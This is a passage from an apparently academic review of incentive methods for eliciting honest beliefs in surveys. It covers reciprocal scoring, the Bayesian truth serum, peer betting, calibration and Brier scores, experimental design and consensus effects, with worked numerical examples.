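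In an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014), which Lehmann reviews, participants repeatedly received a simple piece of information and reported it. When their pay depended on how their report compared with someone else's, they soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. People on fixed pay were more truthful. The design made collusion easy, because participants played many rounds and could see what each combination of reports would earn. Telling the truth also took no effort, so people on fixed pay did not need an extra incentive to do it.

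### Reciprocal scoring

A forecaster has more reason to research a question if she has to predict the answers of people who will research it too. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method based on this idea.

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate with each other.
2. Each forecaster submits an estimate.
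3. The organiser finds the median estimate of each team.
4. Each forecaster's pay falls with the squared distance between her estimate and the other team's median.

Suppose the question is the chance of some disaster this century, and the five members of the other team answer 10, 12, 15, 20 and 60 percent, so their median is 15. If the organiser pays $50 for predicting that median, minus 20 cents for each squared percentage point of error, a prediction of 18 earns $48.20 and a prediction of 30 earns $5. A forecaster who believes the chance is 40 percent but expects the others to settle near 15 will lose the whole $50 by answering 40.

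Karger and colleagues use a small model to show when honesty pays. A forecaster cares to some degree *α* about being right, and the prize gives her a reason of strength *π* to be close to the others. Her best report is a weighted average:

report = (*α* × her estimate of the truth + *π* × her estimate of the others' average) / (*α* + *π*)

In the model, everyone receives equally good, unbiased evidence and has no other information. A participant's best guess about the others' average is therefore the same as her best guess about the truth, and she reports it. But suppose she thinks the others' average will be 20 points too high. If *α* and *π* are equal, she should report 10 points more than she believes, and if the organiser then triples the prize, 15 points more. A larger prize therefore encourages more conformity as well as more research.

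Their answer is to recruit people whose records make a shared bias unlikely. They make a similar argument about private information, such as an untranslated article that only one forecaster has read. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. But one person's discovery hardly moves a median. For the argument to work, the finder would also have to convince many of her teammates, and the forecaster would have to expect that.

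Teams could also settle on an answer that takes little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who each win a prize if all three give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all reach 500 million by careful modelling. In each case nobody gains by changing her answer alone. Only the careful answer remains stable if everyone knows that at least one of them always models carefully, and if they all expect careful modelling to lead to the same number.

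To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked ordinary online participants ten questions about the end of June 2021, including oil prices, temperatures and Covid cases. The answers would become known, so the researchers could check whether people paid for predicting other forecasters' answers also came close to the truth. The analysis covered 1,284 participants in three groups. One group competed for five $100 prizes for accuracy. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people who had excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the control group, five participants chosen at random won $100 each.

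| | Control | Accuracy prize | Reciprocal scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the median participant's best guesses (lower is better) | −0.34 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Error across the full range of possible outcomes (lower is better) | −0.32 | −0.61 | −0.51 |
| Median time for the survey (minutes) | 37 | 41 | 44 |

The errors are measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. Prizes based on reciprocal scoring and prizes based on the true answers both improved accuracy. Reciprocal scoring did as well as using the true answers for best guesses, but slightly worse when participants also had to say how likely higher and lower outcomes were.

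Lehmann objects that this experiment didn't test the central idea. The participants were predicting an elite panel that was itself competing to be right, rather than a group like themselves that was trying to predict them. They may well have thought that the panel's most likely answer was the true one. The result is good evidence for scoring people against trusted experts, but it provides little evidence about whether two teams will stay honest when each is paid only for predicting the other.

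A second study did use two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters each. In August 2020 they estimated how many Americans would die of Covid, and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change that number. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy. The forecasters' median estimate for deaths in 2020 without any new policy was about 280,000, and the reported number was almost 379,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they put the average difference at only 15 percent.

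*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) then proposed reciprocal scoring for forecasts of threats to humanity's survival. A four-month tournament on that subject began the same year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts had incentives to forecast accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

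So far, only the short-range forecasts can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that were settled by mid-2025, on which superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. These results give little reason to prefer either group as the panel for reciprocal scoring. The choice still matters, because if the two groups disagree about a distant risk, forecasters will give different numbers depending on which one they have to predict.

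### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. It is meant to give people an incentive to answer honestly even when they know they are in the minority.

1. Each respondent gives her own answer, for example that people ought to give or that they needn't.
2. She predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer.
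3. Her *prediction score* is higher the closer her predicted shares are to the actual ones.
4. Her *information score* is the natural logarithm of the share who chose her answer divided by the average share that respondents predicted for it.

The last step uses a geometric average, and the respondent's total is a weighted sum of her two scores. The prediction score is a version of the logarithmic scoring rule. For each answer, the researcher multiplies the actual share by the logarithm of the ratio of the predicted share to the actual share, then adds up the results. A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other prediction scores below zero.

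To see why honest answers can earn more, suppose everyone starts out thinking that the share of people who say "needn't give" is equally likely to be 40 percent or 10 percent. A respondent who thinks people needn't give takes her own view as evidence that the view is common, so she raises the chance of the higher figure to 80 percent and predicts a share of 34 percent (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10). A respondent who thinks people ought to give lowers the chance of the higher figure to 40 percent and predicts 22 percent.

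If the true share is 40 percent, the average prediction is about 26.2 percent. "Needn't give" is then more common than predicted, so everyone who chose it gets an information score of ln(40/26.2), or 0.42. The table gives the other possibilities.

| Answer given | Score if 40% say "needn't" | Score if 10% say "needn't" | Average expected by someone who thinks "needn't" | Average expected by someone who thinks "ought to" |
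|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Needn't give" | 0.42 | −0.83 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| "Ought to give" | −0.20 | 0.16 | −0.12 | 0.02 |

Both kinds of respondent expect to score higher by answering truthfully. The respondent who thinks "needn't" expects to be outnumbered two to one, so she would lie under a rule that pays for matching other people's answers. Under this rule, she expects her view to be more common than others predict, because they make their predictions without knowing her opinion, which she counts as evidence.

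The argument depends on everyone starting with the same beliefs and treating their own opinion as evidence of other people's (the consensus effect). It also needs a large group of honest respondents. Suppose one respondent thinks "needn't" but knows that her views are often unusual, so she initially gave the higher figure only a 20 percent chance. Her own opinion raises this to 50 percent, but she still expects −0.20 from the honest answer and −0.02 from "ought to give", so she would do better by lying.

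A group can also beat the serum by agreeing to swap the two answers. If everyone does this and adjusts their predictions to match, they get the same scores as they would for honest answers. The researcher then gets the result backwards and can't tell from the scores. Strangers are unlikely to coordinate this way.

### What respondents learn about the serum

Researchers rarely explain these scores to respondents. In a typical study, respondents read that researchers at MIT have developed an algorithm for detecting truthful answers, and that the people with the highest scores will earn a bonus. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and considers it potentially deceptive, because honesty maximises the score only if other people are honest and the assumptions hold. Because respondents are told so little about the scoring, most tests of the serum measure whether people believe the announcement.

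The announcement does seem to work when people have a reason to lie. Lehmann describes an experiment by Weaver and Prelec in which people gave away 44 percent of their earnings when the donation was real, but said they would give 77 percent when it was hypothetical. With the truth-serum announcement, the hypothetical figure fell to 47 percent. In a study by Barrage and Lee, 40 percent of students voted for a donation when the vote counted and 81 percent when it didn't, and the announcement reduced the second figure only to 66 percent. Weaver and Prelec also ran a version in which they didn't tell people that honesty would earn them more, but showed them their scores after each question. People became less likely to claim they recognised made-up names, which suggests that they can learn to be honest from seeing their scores.

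For ordinary survey opinions, the best evidence is a null result. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to repeat an earlier study by Schoenegger that had found different answers under the serum on four of seven questions. Reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data. The 706 participants in Britain rated their agreement with seven statements, on subjects such as torture, free choice and moral responsibility, and were randomly assigned to one of four groups:

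- A flat fee of £1.15.
- The same fee, plus £1 for the third of participants with the best "quality score".
- The same fee, with a request to predict other people's answers alongside each question.
- The full truth serum, with the announcement, the predictions and £1 for the top third.

The serum group's answers did not differ significantly from the flat-fee group's on any of the seven questions, though one question had a p-value of 0.007006, just above the threshold of 0.007. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting what statisticians conventionally call a small effect, but it could have missed a smaller one.

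A few other comparisons did reach the threshold. On one question, for example, people who only made predictions answered differently from the flat-fee group, perhaps because thinking about other people's opinions changed their own. But the test treated the comparison group's answers as exact, even though they also came from a sample of fewer than 200 people. When Schoenegger and Verheyen used tests that allow for chance in both groups, none of the differences reached the threshold.

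The null result is easy to reconcile with the donation experiments. Anonymous participants have little to gain by misstating their views on determinism, so there is little dishonesty for a reward to correct. The study also measured only whether answers changed. It could not measure whether they became more truthful, because nobody knows what the participants really thought.

### Peer betting

*Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) offers a simpler rule that researchers can explain in full. It works for yes-or-no questions.

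1. The researcher announces a benchmark, such as the 40 percent of people who answered "yes" last week.
2. The respondent answers "yes" or "no".
3. If she answers "yes", she earns a penny for each percentage point by which this week's share of "yes" answers exceeds 40, and loses a penny for each point by which it falls short.
4. If she answers "no", her gains and losses are reversed.

If 55 percent answer "yes" this week, each of them gains 15p and everyone else loses 15p.

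As with the truth serum, honesty pays because a respondent's own experience is evidence about other people's. Suppose she thinks the true share is either 20 or 60 percent, with equal probability, so she expects 40 percent on average. If her answer is "yes", the higher figure becomes 75 percent likely and she expects a share of 50 percent. Answering "yes" then earns her 10p on average. If her answer is "no", she expects a share of about 33 percent, and answering "no" earns her about 7p on average. A "yes" pays whenever it turns out to be more common than the benchmark, even if most people answer "no".

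This requires the benchmark to match what respondents expected before they thought about their own experience. Respondents must also be similar enough for one person's experience to be evidence about the rest, and they must care only about average earnings. A respondent who knows she is unusual can still gain by lying. If she broke a rule last week but thinks most people have become more careful and only 30 percent will answer "yes", she expects to lose 10p with an honest "yes" and earn 10p with a false "no".

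Baillon and colleagues cancel all bets if everyone gives the same answer, so a group that agrees to say "yes" earns nothing. But this safeguard fails if even one person answers "no". If the benchmark is 40 and 99 of 100 people answer "yes", each of those 99 earns 59p, far more than they would probably earn by answering honestly. Lazy respondents can also settle into answering at random, saying "yes" 40 percent of the time. None of them then expects to gain or lose money, so they have no reason to start thinking about the question.

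### Testing peer betting

Baillon and colleagues first tested the rule on questions with known answers. They showed 210 American students ten pairs of boxes containing yellow and blue balls, and asked which box in each pair a virtual coin toss had selected. Before choosing, students could see one ball from the selected box only if they first counted the zeros in a grid of digits. One group received a flat fee of £3.25. Another gained 20p for each right choice and lost 20p for each wrong one. The peer-betting group gained or lost money according to how many others chose the same box.

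| | Flat fee | Peer betting | Accuracy pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 68 | 70 | 72 |
| Counting tasks completed | 72% | 88% | 94% |
| Correct choices to expect if students follow the ball they see | 57% | 58% | 59% |

The percentages in the second row follow from the study's regression estimates. Peer betting increased effort by about two-thirds as much as accuracy pay did. Students in all three groups usually chose the box that their ball indicated, so payment had more effect on whether they looked for evidence than on whether they used it honestly.

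The last row, calculated from the contents of the boxes, shows why more effort could hardly improve accuracy here. Someone who follows the ball is right about 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for a guess. Raising effort from 72 to 94 percent should therefore add only about 2 percentage points to accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that peer betting increases effort, but it can't show a large gain in correct answers.

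The second test asked students in Britain about Covid rules in the autumn of 2020. Nobody could verify their answers. Participants marked eight statements true or false, such as having shared a lift with someone at least once in the past week. Compared with a flat fee, peer betting raised the share of "true" answers by about 10 percentage points in one week and 8 or 9 in the next. A third group saw the previous week's figures but did not bet. Its answers were much like those of the flat-fee group, so seeing the figures can't explain the increase.

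Baillon and colleagues conclude that people admitted more of what they had really done. That is plausible, but the bets could also have produced more "true" answers without making anyone more honest. A participant who suspects that the bets will make others admit more has a financial reason to answer "true" whatever she did, because "true" pays when its share rises. Peer betting also made no clear difference when the statements said "at least twice" instead of "at least once". The researchers suggest that repeated lapses are harder to blame on other people and so more embarrassing to admit.

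### Checking a few answers instead

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and does not yet recommend any of them for practical use, because the evidence is limited and most respondents can't understand the rules. He also describes an alternative for researchers who can check some of the answers. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of ten published experiments would give the same result if repeated, but can afford to repeat only one. She can ask respondents how likely each experiment is to give the same result, pick one at random, repeat it, and pay for that prediction under an ordinary scoring rule. Respondents don't know which experiment she will pick, so they have a reason to be honest about all ten, whatever anyone else says.

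Paying for only one prediction in ten weakens the incentive to answer each one accurately. Under the quadratic rule with a $10 maximum, a respondent who believes 70 percent but says 50 percent loses an average of 4 cents instead of 40. Raising the maximum to $100 would restore the 40-cent loss, and the researcher would still pay each respondent for only one prediction.

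## Measuring accuracy and comparing paid with unpaid answers

When respondents predict something the researcher has recorded, she can calculate exactly how far off each of them was. Judging whether one group predicted better than another is harder, because a group can do better on one measure of accuracy and no better on another.

### Two groups with the same average answer

Suppose five respondents get a flat fee for estimating how many of the 100 people gave, and five others can win a prize for accuracy. The actual number is 40.

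| | Unpaid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 20, 50, 50, 70, 80 | 44, 50, 54, 58, 64 |
| Average answer | 54 | 54 |
| Bias | 14 | 14 |
| Mean absolute error | 22 | 14 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 20.6 | 6.8 |
| Answers within 5 of the truth | 0 | 1 |
| Answers within 10 of the truth | 2 | 2 |
| Error of the middle answer (median) | 10 | 14 |

An error is the answer minus the realised value, so the unpaid respondents' errors are −20, 10, 10, 30 and 40. Their average, 14, is the group's *bias*. Ignoring the minus sign before averaging gives the *mean absolute error*, which is 22.

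Payment reduced the scatter in individual answers here but did not reduce the error they shared. The typical paid respondent was 8 points closer to the truth, but the average answer was 54 with or without payment. The median was less accurate with payment, because the middle unpaid answer happened to be 50.

The two kinds of error add up in a simple way:

average squared error = bias² + spread²

The mean squared error is 196 + 424 = 620 for the unpaid group and 196 + 46 = 242 for the paid group. More money might remove the remaining spread, but everyone would then answer 54 and the mean absolute error would still be 14. Once all the answers are on the same side of the truth, bringing them closer together can't reduce the mean absolute error unless their average also changes.

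Averaging more people's answers also reduces the effect of noise. If a researcher averages the answers of *n* independent respondents, the spread adds only spread²/*n* to the average's expected squared error. With 100 respondents like the unpaid ones, the spread adds about 4 and bias adds 196. Payment that only reduces noise is therefore of little use to someone who wants the group's average, though it is very useful to someone who needs each person's answer.

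The measures also give different results in real data. In the German survey, Grewenig and colleagues found that paying for accuracy raised the share of school-spending answers within the rewarded range from 37 to 50 percent, while the average absolute error did not change significantly. The range ran from 1,332 to 13,468 euros around a true value of 7,400, so an answer of 1,400 counted as roughly correct. A tenth of the unpaid answers were 15,000 euros or more, and a few answers that large can dominate an average.

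### Calibration

A stated probability needs a different test. If a respondent says there is a 70 percent chance that someone gave, and the person didn't, the respondent may still have been right about the odds. But the researcher can take all the times respondents said 70 percent and see how often the event happened. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probability matches that frequency.

In *On Eliciting Beliefs in Strategic Games*, Palfrey and Wang (2007) showed Princeton students recordings of a game in which two players repeatedly chose green or red. One player earned more when the colours matched and the other when they differed. The students saw the first five rounds, then forecast one player's move in each of the next five, learning the result after every round. Sixteen of them earned money under the quadratic rule. The recordings came from an earlier experiment by Nyarko and Schotter,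 whose players had forecast each other's moves under the same rule.

| Stated chance of green | Observers' forecasts | Green chosen | Players' forecasts | Green chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 71 | 36% | 16 | 50% |
| 11–30% | 77 | 44% | 34 | 44% |
| 31–50% | 240 | 50% | 31 | 52% |
| 51–70% | 95 | 53% | 31 | 48% |
| 71–89% | 38 | 71% | 8 | 63% |
| 90% or more | 39 | 51% | 20 | 50% |

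With perfect calibration, the percentages in the third and fifth columns would match those in the first. The observers' percentages mostly rise down the column, but far too slowly, and the players' hardly rise. Individual rows deserve little weight because four observers forecast each move. The 560 forecasts therefore cover only 140 moves, and a few surprising moves could shift a whole row.

The same data show how pooling questions can hide bias. The players' forecasts of green were about 11 points too low for one role and 10 points too high for the other, though neither bias was statistically significant. Averaged over both roles, the bias was less than 1 point. A researcher who asks several questions should calculate the bias for each one before averaging.

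### The Brier score

The *Brier score* condenses a set of probability forecasts into one number. It is the average of the squared error that the quadratic rule penalises, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The score splits into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + *m*(1 − *m*)

Here *m* is the overall frequency of the event. To find the other two terms, the researcher groups forecasts by their stated probability. The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and *m*, which measures how well the respondent separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Both averages weight each group by its number of forecasts.

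Suppose respondents read a short profile of each of the 100 people in the charity example and state the chance that each one gave. Forty of the 100 gave, so the last term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. One respondent ignores the profiles and says 40 percent every time. Two others pick out the same 50 people as looking generous. Of those 50, 30 gave, compared with 10 of the other 50.

| Stated chances | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
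|---|---|---|---|
| 40% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 70% for the generous-looking, 10% for the rest | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 100% for the generous-looking, 0% for the rest | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The respondent in the first row is perfectly calibrated but can't tell who gave. The respondent in the last row knows as much as the one in the middle row, but exaggerates her confidence so much that she scores worse than the first. Payment could plausibly affect resolution and calibration in different ways. A respondent who reads the profiles more carefully should improve her resolution, and one who stops exaggerating her confidence should improve her calibration.

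### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

Many economists summarise calibration with a regression, which fits a straight line to the outcomes:

outcome = intercept + slope × stated probability

One test of calibration is to regress the outcome, coded as 100 if the event happened and 0 if not, on the forecast. Perfect calibration gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. If the forecasts carry no information, the slope is 0. Palfrey and Wang found a slope of 0.30 for the observers under the quadratic rule, with a standard error of 0.09. When an observer's forecast was 10 points higher, green was about 3 percentage points more likely. For the players the slope was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

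A slope of 0.30 shows some knowledge, but too little to justify such bold forecasts. If forecasts have no overall bias and both sides are on a scale from 0 to 1,

Brier score = variance of outcomes + (1 − 2 × slope) × variance of forecasts

If the slope is below one half, the second term is positive, and the respondent would do better to give the overall frequency every time. The observers' Brier score works out to about 0.27. If they had always typed 50, they would have scored 0.25 and earned about 2 cents more per forecast.

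The slope can also mislead. Random typing errors lower it because they add variation unrelated to the outcome, while a pull towards 50 raises it. In the model that Zihlmann uses, a respondent with perfectly calibrated beliefs who puts a weight of 0.3 on the default would produce a slope of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Two groups could therefore both have slopes near 1 even if only one gives good reports, because in the other the random errors and the pull towards 50 offset each other. The researcher should also look at the spread of the answers.

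### What an answer of 50 can mean

On a yes-or-no question, 50 is the right answer for someone who has thought about it and found no reason to lean either way. A 50 is therefore not always a sign of laziness, and a fall in the number of 50s doesn't by itself show that payment improved the predictions. Palfrey and Wang's observers answered 50 between a quarter and a third of the time, while the players did so less than 8 percent of the time, even though the players were no better informed.

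Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked people for probabilities and then asked how sure they were that the correct answer lay within a narrow range around their own. The less sure people were, the closer their stated probabilities were to 50%. When the researchers made the problems harder, for example by replacing numbers with algebraic expressions, people became less sure and their answers moved closer to 50%. Some may have given up on the harder versions, but the pattern is consistent with people being aware of their own uncertainty.

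Some people who answer "50 percent" in a survey mean that they don't know. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) studied surveys in which too many people gave a 50 percent chance to unlikely events such as dying of breast cancer. The excess came from people who meant "I don't know", and it disappeared when the form listed response options instead of leaving a blank. *What can we learn from the fifties?* examined Americans' expectations of share returns between 1999 and 2001, and estimated that at least 65 percent of the 50s conveyed no information.

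Burdea and Woon told all their participants that 50 means "You are totally uncertain," so some of the extra 50s in their flat-fee group may have come from people who followed the instructions exactly.

When a respondent answers 50, the researcher can ask whether they think the two outcomes are about equally likely or just don't know. She should ask this in both the paid and unpaid groups. She should count a fall in the number of 50s as an improvement only if the answers that replace them are closer to the truth.

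### Building the comparison

Palfrey and Wang's observers differed from the players in much more than their role. They came from another experiment, had practised the game for ten rounds and could not state a chance below 10 or above 90 percent. Recoding the players' forecasts to fit those limits did not change the comparison of average bias. To measure the effect of payment, a researcher has to assign respondents to paid and unpaid groups at random, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance.

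She should then set the flat fee equal to the paid group's average pay. If a pilot shows that 30 percent of respondents win a $5 prize, the flat fee should be $1.50. She could also give each flat-fee respondent whatever a randomly chosen member of the paid group earned, which would match the uncertainty of the payment as well. A flat fee may itself affect answers. Burdea and Woon note that people may put in some effort in return for it, as they might for a gift, and Healy cites work by Glenn Harrison in which a flat fee largely removed the bias found with hypothetical payments. If she wants to draw conclusions about surveys that pay nothing, she needs a third group that gets no payment.

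Paid and unpaid groups should read the same instructions except where the payment differs. Burdea and Woon gave every group the same slider and the same questions. The paid groups read that accurate reports would maximise their chance of a bonus, while the flat-fee group read "You should report your beliefs as accurately as possible." Without that sentence, only the paid groups would have been prompted to be accurate, and the comparison would have mixed the effect of the reminder with that of the reward. A comparison also tests only the payment rules it includes, so the online study by Banko-Ferran and colleagues provides little evidence about how well a simple prize would have worked.

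Burdea and Woon also measured attention and number skills before they mentioned payment, so the payment rule could not have affected these measurements. Dropout was 12 percent in the flat-fee group and 11 percent in each of the other groups. If many more people had dropped out of the longer paid versions, those who stayed would not have been comparable with the flat-fee group.

### Separating thought, searching and honesty

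A difference between the two groups' answers shows that paying for accuracy changed them, but not how it did so. Adding more groups helps to find out, and the last two in this table are modelled on the German study.

| Group | What respondents get or do | What a difference from the first group suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Answer the question | |
| Accuracy prize | Can win money for a close answer | The combined effect of payment |
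| Flat fee with a delay | Wait 30 seconds and type a reason before answering | More thought |
| Flat fee with a search invitation | May look for information online | Looking up |
| Flat fee with a plea | Read that accuracy matters to the researcher | A wish to please |

The researcher can then see which of the other groups the prize group most resembles. Comparing response times also helps, but the paid group usually has more to read. Grewenig and colleagues allowed for this by predicting each respondent's time from their speed on the rest of the survey. Respondents paid for accuracy spent about 20 seconds longer on the earnings question than predicted.

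A researcher can't ensure honesty just by asking for it, so she has to vary the reason for dishonesty. She can have a random half of the respondents in each of the flat-fee and prize groups make the charity choice before they predict what others did. If the prize changes predictions more among people who have just made the choice, some of them were probably using their predictions as excuses when no prize was offered. She should compare everyone who faced the choice with everyone who didn't. Singling out the people who kept the money would undo the random assignment, because their beliefs may differ from those of the others.

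### How many respondents

Researchers usually express the difference they want to detect in standard deviations. If respondents' absolute errors have a standard deviation of 15 points, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is 3 points. The number of people needed in each group is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For *d* = 0.2, the formula gives about 390 people per group. For *d* = 0.5, it gives 63.

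Burdea and Woon designed their study to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations. With the roughly 155 people per group they ended up with, a real difference of 0.2 standard deviations would have produced a significant result only about 42 percent of the time. They found that payment did not change average accuracy on questions with known odds, which is good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one.

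The honesty test needs far more people, because it compares two differences. It needs about 785 respondents in each of four groups, or 3,140 in all, to detect a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between the prize's effect on people who faced the choice and its effect on people who didn't. Asking each person several questions reduces the noise in that person's average error, but the answers aren't independent observations, since someone who overestimates generosity once will probably do it again.

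The researcher should also pick her main measure before she sees the data. If she tests four independent measures at the 5 percent level, she has a 19 percent chance of finding at least one "effect" when payment does nothing. The risk is lower, but not zero, when the measures overlap, as measures of accuracy do. Bias is a suitable main measure for a study of shared misperceptions, and mean absolute error for a study of how much individuals know. Sampling error in the reference group cancels out when she compares the average paid and unpaid answers, but it can still affect which average looks closer to the truth.

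### Noise hides the link between belief and behaviour

Suppose people's real beliefs about the number of givers have a standard deviation of 15 points, and people give $1 more for every 10 extra givers they expect. If the reports contain random noise that also has a standard deviation of 15 points, the researcher will find a link only half as strong:

measured slope = true slope × variance of beliefs / (variance of beliefs + variance of noise)

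The fraction is 225/450, or 0.5, so gifts seem to rise by 50 cents for every 10 extra givers. If payment halves the standard deviation of the noise, the fraction rises to 0.8 and the estimate to 80 cents. The paid group then seems to act on its beliefs more than the unpaid group does, although payment hasn't changed anyone's beliefs or gifts.

Schlag and colleagues see tentative evidence in the literature that beliefs and actions are more closely linked when researchers pay for the beliefs. One explanation is that payment reduces noise. They also mention that payment may lead people to think harder about the game, and that people may state beliefs that justify what they did.

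A pull towards a default has the opposite effect on this slope. If everyone's report moves 30 percent of the way towards 50, a 10-point difference in belief becomes a 7-point difference in reports, so gifts appear to change more with each point of belief than they really do.

To estimate the noise, the researcher can ask the same question twice. If the errors in the two answers are independent, the correlation between the answers equals the fraction in the formula, and she can correct the measured slope by dividing it by that correlation. If people remember their first answer, the correlation will be too high and the correction too small. Asking twice also doesn't detect a mistake that a respondent makes both times.

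When answers are less noisy, later studies need fewer people. Healy summarizes this argument in slides as "Paying for power!" Suppose a researcher wants to detect a 5-point difference between the average beliefs of two populations. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, she needs about 390 people from each. If payment reduces it to 20 points, she needs about 250. Paying would then save money if it raised the cost per respondent by less than 56 percent.

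### Accurate answers can be insincere

Misreporting a belief to excuse one's own behaviour can accidentally bring the report closer to the truth, just as dislike of risk can. Suppose 40 of the 100 people gave, and a respondent who kept her $10 believes that 60 did but says 40 to look ordinary. A prize that makes her report honestly raises her error from 0 to 20.

Schlag and colleagues describe three ways to judge a report besides comparing it with what people did, each with a limitation. Researchers can ask about events with known odds, but a respondent may only copy the number off the screen. They can check whether people act on the beliefs they state, but this requires assumptions about what people want, because a generous person and a selfish one may act differently on the same belief. They can also test whether the stated chances of "gave" and "did not give" add up to 100 percent, but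 someone can pass that test by answering 50 to both questions, whatever they believe.

For a more informative test of honesty, the researcher can write down, before collecting any data, which way each respondent would want to distort the answer. People who kept the money have a reason to say that few others gave, so if payment makes them more honest, their estimates should rise, whether or not that brings them closer to 40. Thinking harder might also raise their estimates, but it should change the answers of people who never faced the choice and have nothing to excuse, too.

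## How well people predict another group's behaviour

People repeatedly make some errors in prediction tasks, even when they are paid for accuracy. A common error is making predictions that are too close to the middle. In *Do players correctly estimate what others do?*, Huck and Weizsacker (2002) had one group of participants predict how often a second group picked each option in a set of choices between lotteries. On average, the predictors identified the more popular option but put its share too close to an even split.

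Some predictions earned money under the quadratic rule and others under a bidding mechanism, related to probability matching, in which people name a price. The overall pattern was similar under both, so the quadratic rule's tendency to push cautious people towards 50 percent is probably not the whole explanation. The quadratic rule consistently gave more accurate predictions than the bidding mechanism. Because both mechanisms paid for accuracy, the experiment can't show whether payment weakens the pull towards 50 percent.

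Predictions near the middle can be rational. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 70 percent chance that 80 of 100 people chose the safer lottery and a 30 percent chance that only 20 did. If the penalty is the square of her error, her best prediction is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62. If 80 people did choose it, her prediction is 18 too low only because she wasn't sure which lottery was more popular.

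A group's average can also be too cautious when some of its members are too bold. Suppose the true share is 70 percent, and three respondents answer 50, 50 and 90. Their average is about 63, which is too close to the middle, but the only person who didn't answer 50 overshot by 20 points. This is one way to reconcile Huck and Weizsacker's result with that of Palfrey and Wang, whose observers made forecasts that were far too confident. Researchers will tend to find caution if they average the answers for a given true share, and overconfidence if they check how often the bold answers came true, possibly in the same data.

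The pull toward the middle can appear even when people are predicting a computer. In *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation* (Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues, 2020), participants bid in an auction against a computer that chose its bid at random from a given range, then stated their beliefs about its bid and were rewarded for accuracy. Their reported beliefs bunched together more than the computer's actual bids did. So at least part of the pull seems to come from how people handle or report probabilities, rather than from misjudging other people.

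### Expecting others to do as you do

Psychologists long called the consensus effect the "false consensus effect" and treated it as an error. The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected that a person's own choice is evidence about other people's choices. The Bayesian truth serum and peer betting rely on the same assumption.

The size of a legitimate effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose a respondent in the charity example starts with no idea how many people gave, so that every share from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely to her. After she sees some choices, including her own, her best estimate is

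expected share = (givers seen + 1) / (people seen + 2)

If a predictor has seen only her own choice, she should expect 67 percent of the group to give if she gave, and 33 percent if she didn't. Neither answer is a mistake. If she also sees that two of four strangers gave, she should predict 57 percent if she gave and 43 percent if she didn't. Once she has seen 100 strangers' choices, her own choice should change her prediction by less than 1 point.

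On this view, the false consensus effect is an error only when people give their own choice more weight than a stranger's. Engelmann and Strobel (2000), in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*, tested for this with paid predictions. In each round, 16 people chose between two options and then estimated the choices of some of the others. According to the summary in *Opinions on the Tax Deductibility of Mortgages*, each participant saw what four of the others had chosen and predicted the remaining 11. Participants used their own choice but gave it no more weight than each stranger's, and overall they gave it too little. In half of the rounds they saw no other choices, and Engelmann and Strobel describe those results as difficult to interpret.

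The title gives both money and information as reasons the error disappeared, but the experiment can't separate them, because participants could earn money for accuracy whether or not they saw other people's choices. The follow-up suggests that information was responsible. Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *The False Consensus Effect*, found that the error came back when participants had to make a small effort to retrieve the same facts. Most participants ignored useful evidence unless the researchers handed it to them "on a silver platter". A prize for accuracy may therefore not make people use a relevant statistic that is only mentioned somewhere in the instructions.

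Most prediction tasks don't show respondents anyone else's choices. The best recent figures are in He, Shorrer and Xia's *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025). Their main subject is AI, but in September 2025 they also had 300 Americans make nine economic decisions and then predict other participants' average choices. They paid 10 cents for each prediction within 10 percent of the true average.

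| Decision | Average choice | Average prediction | Spread of predictions (standard deviation) | Slope of predictions on own choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 31.0 | 33.2 | 21.5 | 0.33 |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 20.1 | 23.9 | 20.4 | 0.55 |
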